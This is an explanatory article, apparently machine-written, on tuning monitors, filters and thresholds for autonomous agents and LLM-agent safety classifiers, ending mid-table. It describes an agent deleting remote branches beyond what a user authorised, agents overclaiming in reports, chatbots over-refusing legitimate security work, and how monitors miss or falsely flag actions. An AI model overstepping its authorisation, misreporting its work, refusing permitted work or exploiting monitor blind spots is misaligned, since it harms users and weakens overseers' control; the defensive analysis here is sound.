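# Calibrating Monitors and Filters in Autonomous Agents, and the Cost of False Alarms

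## What a monitor does in an autonomous agent, and what counts as a false alarm

An autonomous agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots, as well as programs in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by calling other software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an LLM agent into four parts: the language model, which plans and chooses actions; a memory of earlier steps; tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or change something; and the environment the tools reach, such as a web browser or a company's code.

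Agents make mistakes, some of which are hard to undo, so developers attach monitors. A monitor reads evidence about an agent's inputs, actions or progress and can raise an alarm. A filter smooths, rejects, removes or labels input before the agent or the monitor uses it. A false alarm is an alarm on an action or a run that was acceptable.

### The loop, and where a monitor can sit

An agent works in a loop. It observes something (a file, a camera frame, a server's reply), decides what to do next, acts, and observes the result. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. Many papers call it a trajectory.

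*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of its coding agent, describes an incident that makes a good running example. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, stored either locally on the programmer's own machine or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

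A monitor could have intervened at several points. It could check what the agent reads, in this case the list of branches the server returned. Anthropic runs a probe over files, web pages and command output to look for planted instructions that might hijack the agent. A monitor could also check the delete command after the agent writes it and before it executes; Anthropic uses a separate classifier to check proposed actions. Or it could track progress through the run. *Learn then Bet* (2026) lists warning signs for a coding agent: three tool calls fail in a row, the same call recurs with the same input, or many calls go by without an edit. For robots, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that tracks how long it has been since a robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between two checkpoints.

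### Signal, score, threshold, response

Any of these monitors has four parts, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The signal is the evidence the monitor receives. For the branch deletion, Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the result. The score is a number the monitor computes from the signal, and a higher score means the action is more suspicious. Suppose the deletion scores 0.7. The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, say 0.6. The response is whatever happens after the alarm.

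Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) build a monitor this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. An outside model rates the output so far, and a single threshold turns the rating into an alarm. What to do next (halt, ask a stronger checker, or call a person) is a separate decision. The rating, which they call the signal, measures safety, so the alarm sounds when it falls below the threshold.

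A monitor's threshold is not always explicit. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier outputs only a yes or a no, and its instruction to "err on the side of blocking" has the same effect as a low threshold.

Monitors respond to problems in different ways. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets a check on a tool call either reject the call with a message or halt the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds the option of pausing until a person approves. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small model to predict failure, with a threshold of 0.6. They tried both undoing the agent's last action so that it could retry and letting the action stand with a warning added.

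The response can also depend on how much the developer trusts the check. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) do this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* for data that an agent fetches from online services. If a check has held on *n* clean examples, they estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). When a check fails, their system withholds the data only if that estimate is 1% or less, and otherwise passes it on with a warning. A check learned from examples therefore needs at least 98 clean ones before it can block any data.

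### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor checks 200 actions that a coding agent proposes in a week, and a careful reviewer later judges 20 of them harmful and 180 acceptable.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| No alarm | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The detection rate, also called recall or power, is the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The other 4 harmful actions are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that raise an alarm, 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 16 of 25, or 64%.

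The false-alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false. In this table, 5% of acceptable actions raise an alarm, while 36% of alarms are false. The second figure also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful actions are.

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, counting each call separately. At that rate, if errors were independent, about a third of runs with 100 checked calls would contain at least one false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count whole outputs, and an alarm at any step flags the whole output. A monitor with a 0.4% rate by their measure would therefore raise far fewer false alarms.

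Using the table also requires knowing which column an action belongs in. For the remote deletion, that depends on the user, since the command and its score are the same either way. An alarm is correct if she wanted only her local branches deleted, but false if she owns the repository and wanted the branches on the server deleted too. Anthropic found the same difficulty with misses. In most of those it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated a loosely related remark from the user as consent. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the false alarms of input checks partly to weak detectors, but more to unclear boundaries between what is secure and what is not.

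### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Both errors would vanish if every harmful action scored higher than every acceptable one. In practice the scores overlap. The 200 actions might spread out like this:

| Score | Acceptable actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 54 | 1 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.6 to just under 0.8 | 8 | 7 |
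| 0.8 and above | 1 | 9 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives the counts in the earlier table. Lowering it to 0.4 lets the monitor catch 19 of the 20 harmful actions but raises false alarms from 9 to 36. Raising it to 0.8 leaves only 1 false alarm, but the monitor then misses 11 harmful actions. Any change to the threshold reclassifies all the actions scored between the old and new values, both acceptable and harmful, and the best setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

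Anthropic's figures for a working product show the tradeoff between false alarms and misses. Its classifier is a cascade that runs a quick check first, then a slower one with written-out reasoning on whatever the quick check flags. The quick check alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real overreaching actions. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. The set held only 52 overreaching actions, so 17% is about nine of them, and the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

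Engineers who monitor physical sensors face the same choice. They compare each reading with the value a model of the system predicts and raise an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the usual false alarm rates of 4.6% for a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.3% for three. It misleadingly pairs these with "detection probabilities" of 95.4% and 99.7%, which are the shares of healthy readings that stay inside the limits. The detection rate depends on the size of the fault and falls as the threshold rises. With normally distributed noise, a fault that shifts the gap by three standard deviations crosses the two-deviation threshold about 84% of the time and the three-deviation threshold half the time.

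A developer can reduce both errors at once only by making the two distributions overlap less, which takes a better signal or a better way of scoring it. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. One came from a separate model trained to grade each step. The other was the solving model's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, the grader caught over 90% of the wrong solutions and the confidence measure caught about half.

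### Three jobs that go by the name of monitoring

Some monitors predict that a task will fail. If an agent has run the same listing command four times and has not yet deleted a branch, for example, a failure predictor might raise an alarm. The alarm is false if the run would have succeeded without intervention. This is hard to observe, because once the monitor has intervened, nobody sees how the run would have ended. Vasudev and colleagues stress that an intervention can rescue a failing run but can also disrupt a sound one. Even a correct alarm may be of no use if there is no better option than carrying on. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulated cases, a robot drops a block where it can hardly reach it. If the robot carries on, it repeatedly fails to grasp the block and times out. The alarm is useful in this case only because a reset is available and completes the task.

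Other monitors look for actions that are unsafe or that nobody authorised, even if they complete the task. Deleting every old remote branch, for example, might complete the clean-up but go beyond what the user allowed. A false alarm here means that the monitor blocked something the user had permitted. How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system handles a block. Anthropic's system returns the block to the agent as a message with a reason, so the agent usually has to retry once. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the user.

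A monitor can also look for faulty input, where the agent reasons well from bad data. Suppose the agent asks a server how many branches are both old and merged (already folded into the main code), but the server ignores the "merged" filter and returns the wrong number without an error. Dip and colleagues call this a silent failure and found at least one case in 11 of 15 public research services. They propose sending related queries and checking that the answers add up. The counts of old merged and old unmerged branches must sum to the count of all old branches, so if the server reports 40 old branches in total, 40 merged and 28 unmerged, at least one count is wrong.

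A false alarm in this job means that the monitor treats sound data as faulty, so the agent misses an answer it could have had. When Dip and colleagues gave an LLM judge the results of such checks, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean runs. Comparing that 13.9% false-alarm rate with Anthropic's 0.4% doesn't show which monitor is better, because the rates use different units and the monitors do different jobs, in which false alarms cause different harm.

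### Where the noise comes in

Noise is variation in the evidence that is unrelated to what the monitor is looking for, and it can enter through the input. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six language models and recorded whether each agent treated the result as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and in 26.8% when no fault was planted. Some of these last responses were correct, because the test environments produce authentication failures and other real errors of their own. A monitor that reads tool results has to detect problems amid the same background errors.

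The score can also be noisy. Many monitors use a language model as a judge, and its verdict on the same input can change even when the model is fixed and its randomness setting is zero, though developers often assume otherwise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran such judges ten times on identical comparisons of chatbot answers. The main judge's verdicts flipped about 5% of the time overall, and about 40% of the time on the items where they flipped at all. Other judges' rates ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%. All the judges ran on one cloud platform and none was judging an agent's actions, so the exact rates may not carry over to agent monitors, but the flips will probably still be concentrated on close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, over five passes through a set of graded chemistry answers, a scoring model changed its verdict only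 on cases whose average score lay within 0.1 of the 0.5 mark. If the remote deletion scores 0.61 against a threshold of 0.6, the alarm may well sound on one pass and not on the next.

The labels used to judge the monitor are noisy too. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and the same 56 actions from a coding agent's run, and asked where somebody should have intervened. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The annotators who flagged 6 and 15 actions had none in common. If a monitor flagged exactly the 15 actions on the longer list, scoring it against the shorter list would count 15 false alarms and 6 misses. This comparison covers only one run and three annotators, so it is weak evidence of how often annotators disagree in general.

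Another problem with labels for failure prediction is that the same agent can finish the same task in different states. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model finished in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A single rerun without the monitor is therefore weak evidence about whether an alarm on the original run was false.

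## Filtering random noise before it raises an alarm

Random errors make a monitor's score too high on some readings and too low on others, so several readings taken together are more reliable than one. The standard filters all rely on this. They delay alarms because the monitor has to wait for more readings, and each works only if the noise behaves as the filter's designer assumed.

### Averages and medians

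A moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the last *n* readings. If the errors are independent, this divides the spread of the noise by the square root of *n*, so averaging four readings halves it.

The average also takes longer to show real changes. If a drone climbs suddenly from 100 to 110 metres, a four-reading average of its altitude goes to 102.5, 105, 107.5 and then 110. Large glitches still distort the average. A single false reading of 140 metres raises it to 110 for four readings, the same level it reached after the real climb.

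A median filter uses the middle value of recent readings instead of their average. With five readings, it filters out up to two glitches, however large, and shows a real jump in full at the third new reading. For ordinary small noise, a median needs roughly 50% more readings than an average to be equally precise.

Both methods weaken or erase events that are real but brief. This matters little for a monitor that predicts failure from a slow build-up of errors, but it is a serious problem for one that looks for a single harmful action. A median filter would remove one remote deletion among forty harmless commands just as it would remove a glitch.

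### Persistence rules and separate on and off levels

A persistence rule raises the alarm only when *k* of the last *n* readings cross the threshold. Suppose 5% of a monitor's readings cross it wrongly. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive readings are all wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. In a run of 100 readings, a rule requiring three crossings in a row would raise a false alarm about 1.2% of the time, compared with more than 99% if every crossing raised an alarm.

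However, errors are often not independent. Mud on a camera lens, for example, spoils consecutive frames. If a wrong reading is followed by another 60% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.8%, which is 144 times higher than if the errors were independent. If one cause always spoils all three readings, the rule leaves the rate at 5%.

Requiring persistence also makes the monitor miss more real faults. A fault that crosses the threshold on 80% of readings will cross it on three given readings in a row only 51% of the time. If the fault lasts, later readings will probably catch it, but a short one may be missed. A less strict rule requires only two of three readings to cross the threshold. With independent errors, this rule catches the same fault 90% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Both figures are better than those for a single reading, so the rule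 is an improvement if the agent can safely wait for three readings.

Hysteresis, which sets separate levels for starting and stopping an alarm, keeps the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when a score hovers around a threshold. The alarm might start at 0.7 and stop only when the score falls below 0.5. Scores of 0.61, 0.59, 0.62 and 0.58 would switch an alarm with a single threshold of 0.6 on and off twice, but they wouldn't change the state of this one. A lone spike to 0.75 would still start the alarm, and hysteresis may keep it on long after the spike. A problem that holds the score at a steady 0.65 wouldn't start it at all.

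### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A persistence rule ignores how far each reading crosses the threshold, and one low reading can wipe out the count. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total instead:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k)

Here Sₜ is the score at step *t*, usually scaled so that ordinary steps average about zero, and *k* is an allowance subtracted at every step. The monitor raises an alarm when the total W reaches a chosen level. Because the total never drops below zero, a long quiet spell can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

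With *k* = 0.5 and an alarm level of 3, a run might go like this:

| Step | Score | Score minus *k* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 (alarm) |

No single score comes near 3, and a rule that requires three consecutive scores of at least 1 would not raise an alarm because the score at step 4 is below 1. CUSUM raises an alarm at step 6 because most of the scores are somewhat high.

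If the total is zero, a single spike of 3.2 raises it to 2.7, which is too low to trigger an alarm. If the following scores are close to zero, the total then falls by about 0.5 a step. Until it returns to zero, the monitor is unusually sensitive, and a score of just 0.8 on the step after the spike would trigger the alarm. A spike of 3.5 would trigger it alone, so a designer who expects large spikes should cap each score before adding it.

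The delay is shorter when the signs of trouble are stronger. Scores averaging 1.5 reach the alarm level in about three steps, while scores averaging 0.8 take about ten. CUSUM also relies on harmless scores averaging well below *k*. If a software update raises that average to 0.6, the total climbs by 0.1 a step and the monitor will raise an alarm after about 30 steps even though nothing is wrong.

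### Voting among sensors and rejecting outliers

When a machine has several sensors for the same quantity, the filter can compare their readings instead of waiting. The median of three readings stays close to the true value no matter how badly one sensor fails. The designer has to pay for the extra sensors, and the method breaks down when two sensors fail in the same way, because the median is then a faulty reading.

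A filter can also predict each reading from the previous ones and from what the machine has been doing, then discard the reading if it falls too far from the prediction. Fault detectors for physical sensors make a similar comparison but raise an alarm instead. Ordinary readings pass without delay, and a limit of three standard deviations wrongly discards very few good ones.

The filter causes problems when its prediction is wrong. If a gust throws a drone off course, accurate readings of its position will be far from the predicted one, so the filter discards them. It then relies on the prediction for longer, and its estimate drifts further from the drone's true position. It also hides the event from any monitor that reads the filtered data. Designers therefore limit how long a filter may go without accepting a new reading, and they have to decide what it should accept when it reaches that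 limit.

### Qantas Flight 72

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, concerns a filter that accepted a wrong reading. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send spikes, brief false values that it labelled as valid. Two minutes later the flight computers pitched the nose down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

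The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Too high an angle makes the wing stall, so the computers lower the nose when they detect one. According to the ATSB, the computers checked three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second but used the average of only the first two. They didn't use the median because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be one of their wrong values.

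Several filters protected this average. One limited how fast it could change. Another, a persistence rule, made the computers stop using a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its value differed too much from the median of the three for more than one second. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

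When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted one new average without comparing it with the median or limiting its change. A spike of less than a second could therefore start the hold without getting the unit rejected, and a second spike would pass through unfiltered if it was present when the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with sensor 1 at 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 at 2.3, which gave an average of about 26. Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

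Airbus added the hold when it redesigned an earlier filtering algorithm. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the original algorithm rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds for the hold as the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring.

Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had very few. If spikes are that rare and unrelated, two of them will almost never fall 1.2 seconds apart, but a faulty unit that keeps producing spikes makes that spacing far more likely. The one-second rule failed for a related reason. It assumed that a broken unit would stay wrong continuously. The filter handled the noise its designers expected very well. The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on these aircraft,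 so measuring the filter's average performance could not have revealed the flaw.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that Uber had built into the software because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the human operator in the driver's seat to take over if the danger was real, but the software did not alert her when the second began.

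The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 44 mph. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It didn't brake hard because Uber had designed it to do so only when hard braking could prevent the collision altogether. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

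The earlier seconds went to waste because the software kept changing its mind about what it was tracking:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
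| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a path, much like a CUSUM monitor whose total resets to zero with every new label. The software treated a new label as a new object, so noise in the labels made it discard good evidence about movement. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled the woman it was tracking as a pedestrian.

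This probably did more harm than the one-second delay. The software limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared per second. At that rate, braking from the moment it detected the emergency would have cut the car's speed by only about 8 mph before impact. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, which kept the earlier positions and allowed for people crossing mid-block, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

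The delay still relied on a bad assumption, because waiting a second to confirm a hazard is safe only if the hazard appears well before the car has to act, or if someone else is ready to act during that second. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safeguards against inattentive operators as a contributing factor.

Uber later shortened the delay and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests the delay had prevented few of them. The evidence is limited, though, because Uber supplied the figures itself and had also changed other parts of the software, cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, and confined testing to a one-mile loop.

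### Asking a language model more than once

A developer can filter random noise out of a language-model judge's verdicts by asking it the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. How much this helps depends first on how often the verdict changes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly agents had reported on 774 runs in which they hadn't looked at every file they were supposed to. Given identical input eight times, it reached the same verdict every time on 91.1% of the runs. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus changed its verdict 1.1% of the time on identical repeats with randomness set to zero. Adding a string of random characters to the prompt raised the rate to 2.4%.

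Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found much less stable verdicts. Two small OpenAI models compared each pair of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote verdict. The test was deliberately hard, since both answers in each pair were good. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so part of the variation may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. The typical pair was fairly stable. The median share of verdicts against the majority was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and a few close calls raised the average.

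Unstable verdicts cluster on close calls, so a developer can avoid most repeat queries by repeating only those whose score lies near the threshold. Voting can make the verdicts on these cases much more consistent by removing random error, but it makes them more accurate only when the judge is right on most passes. If a judge wrongly flags an acceptable action on 30% of passes, the majority of five independent passes will flag it only 16% of the time. But if the judge wrongly flags the action on 80% of passes, the majority will flag it 94% of the time.

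Copies of one model tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with small models that estimated unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. Subtracting the mean error for each question and run removed almost all of that correlation. Each answer therefore contained an error the model repeated on every attempt, plus random noise that varied between attempts, and averaging could remove only the noise.

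*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found the same problem in judges comparing chatbot answers. When one Qwen3 model voted repeatedly, its errors had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. For one MiniMax model, the range was 0.664 to 0.706. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of such combined votes to within two percentage points by assuming that each case has its own chance of error. Under the same statistical model, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate and an error correlation of 0.95 would raise three false alarms in a row about 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.0125% if its errors were independent.

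Extra votes help less when the judges' errors are correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. For example, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes.

Using different models helps only modestly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, at 0.56, and they shared errors even when they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel from seven model families scored 72.0% on one reading comprehension test, while its best member alone scored 71.8%.

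The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference in shared errors between models of the same family and other models. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is better to measure the overlap on the monitor's own cases than to infer it from who developed the models. Of the combinations tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, mixes of leading commercial models and openly available ones worked best.

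Repeating a question also can't correct for the effect of its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of agents' runs and a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. In four small models, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was rerun. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. For a small judge, it is probably better to reword the policy in some of the extra queries than to repeat the original in all of them.

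## Harmless actions and text that look dangerous

Some false alarms are systematic, meaning that the monitor is consistently wrong about one kind of acceptable event, so averaging repeated checks doesn't help. The overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's acceptable actions delete temporary files, and a monitor wrongly flags half of those deletions and nothing else. Its false-alarm rate is only 1%, but someone who uses the agent mostly to delete temporary files will see alarms on nearly half of its actions.

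Systematic false alarms have three main causes, which need different fixes. An event may only look like harmful ones, in which case the alarm should stop if someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. The monitor may lack information about what the user authorised and need to be given it. Or it may be measuring a proxy that often accompanies harm but isn't the harm itself, so the developer has to change what it measures.

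### Text that resembles an attack

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injected instructions, the text attackers plant to hijack an agent. A question such as "Can I ignore the previous warning and install this program?" would fit. Any alarm a filter raises on these prompts is a false alarm, because they are all harmless.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran the test on eight guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. There were 113 prompts for each number of trigger words, and the false-alarm rates per prompt were:

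| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Granite Guardian's increase, from 2 prompts to 12, is clearly too large to be chance. Qwen3Guard's highest rate amounts to only four prompts. A guard can also get a perfect score by never raising an alarm. ShieldGemma raised no alarms here, but on tests that include harmful text, its three versions averaged between 35 and 75 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate, while LLaDA-Guard averaged 85.

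LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model. Most guards read a text and output a single verdict. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and estimates how likely they would be if the text were unsafe, then how likely they would be if it were safe:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard raises an alarm when its score is above zero. The score adds up evidence from words throughout the text, so one suspicious phrase should have less influence. This reduces false alarms on harmless text that looks dangerous but doesn't eliminate them. On a set of harmless prompts with questions such as "how to kill a mosquito", LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3.

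Chatbots make the same mistake when they refuse harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, collected 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so each refusal was a false alarm, although it came from the model itself rather than a separate monitor. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls these outright refusals, but the study also counted polite deflections and answers too vague to use.

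The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. These rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words and that those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals had some other trigger.

Campbell and colleagues found further evidence of this when they tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused request and one answered request, a predictor that used only attack words and claims of authorisation would pick out the refused one 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A predictor that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, would pick it out 83% of the time. The models seem to have reacted more to the subject than to particular words, so removing a few words from a blocklist would probably not have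 helped much. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and none about reading logs.

Users had similar complaints about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its classifiers check for dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and hand flagged requests to a less capable model. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards. A low rate across all users could still mean frequent false alarms for a cancer researcher. The French site Developpez.com reported, in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, that simple tasks such as code analysis also triggered the safeguards. These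 are individual complaints, so they can't show how common the errors were.

The cybersecurity cases are especially hard because the same tools can help both defenders and attackers, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. A defender and an attacker might send exactly the same request to analyse a piece of code, in which case the wording cannot be used to tell them apart.

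### Context that the monitor lacks or ignores

The same tool call, such as one that deletes remote branches, can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user authorised. A monitor that is given only the call will either miss the harmful case or block the legitimate one.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small language model to check an agent's tool calls before they run. It can also judge completed runs. They examined all 575 of its errors on five test sets by hand, and assigned each of the 307 false alarms to one main cause:

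| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious context that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor-quality work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised external action, or broad but authorised scope | 15 | 4.9% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

A developer can use these figures to decide where to look first, but they are shares of the false alarms, so they don't measure how often StepGuard flags a harmless use of a sensitive tool.

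StepGuard had much of the context it needed, including the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, and its instructions say that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe. Zheng, Li and colleagues conclude that it can still give too much weight to which tool the agent is using and too little to what the user authorised. Many of these errors therefore occur partly because a harmless action resembles a dangerous one, with the tool's name contributing to the false alarm as trigger words do in NotInject.

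The 79 alarms on suspicious context involve agents that handled a risk properly. In one test case that StepGuard judged correctly, a user asks an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares but adds an instruction to announce a fraud investigation instead. The agent ignores the added instruction and publishes only the verified signal. A monitor that reacts to the fraud claim would stop an agent that had acted correctly.

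Telling a model that a task is authorised can even make it more likely to refuse. In Campbell and colleagues' data, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to distrust such claims. When the researchers reworded requests to remove the claims, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. However, the researchers describe rewording only the requests that the models had refused, and the models might have accepted some of those on a second try without any rewording.

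Requests that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary had the highest refusal rate, 50%. The published rates imply only about ten such requests, so the figure is very uncertain.

### Checking a proxy instead of the harm

After an agent reads some data, somebody else may change it while the agent is planning its action. Developers can protect against this with a commit guard, a check that runs just before the agent's action takes effect. A common kind blocks the action if the data has changed since the agent read it. Out-of-date data is only a proxy for danger, because some changes make the planned action unsafe and others don't affect it.

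Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how often this proxy is wrong. In one of their examples, an agent reads that a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) has passed validation, and decides to promote it. They compared three guards. The first blocks the action after any change in the system, and the second blocks it only if the snapshot's version number has changed. The third ignores versions and checks the conditions for a safe promotion: the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has already promoted it, policy allows the promotion and the data is intact.

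| Change before the promotion | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Block | Block | Block |
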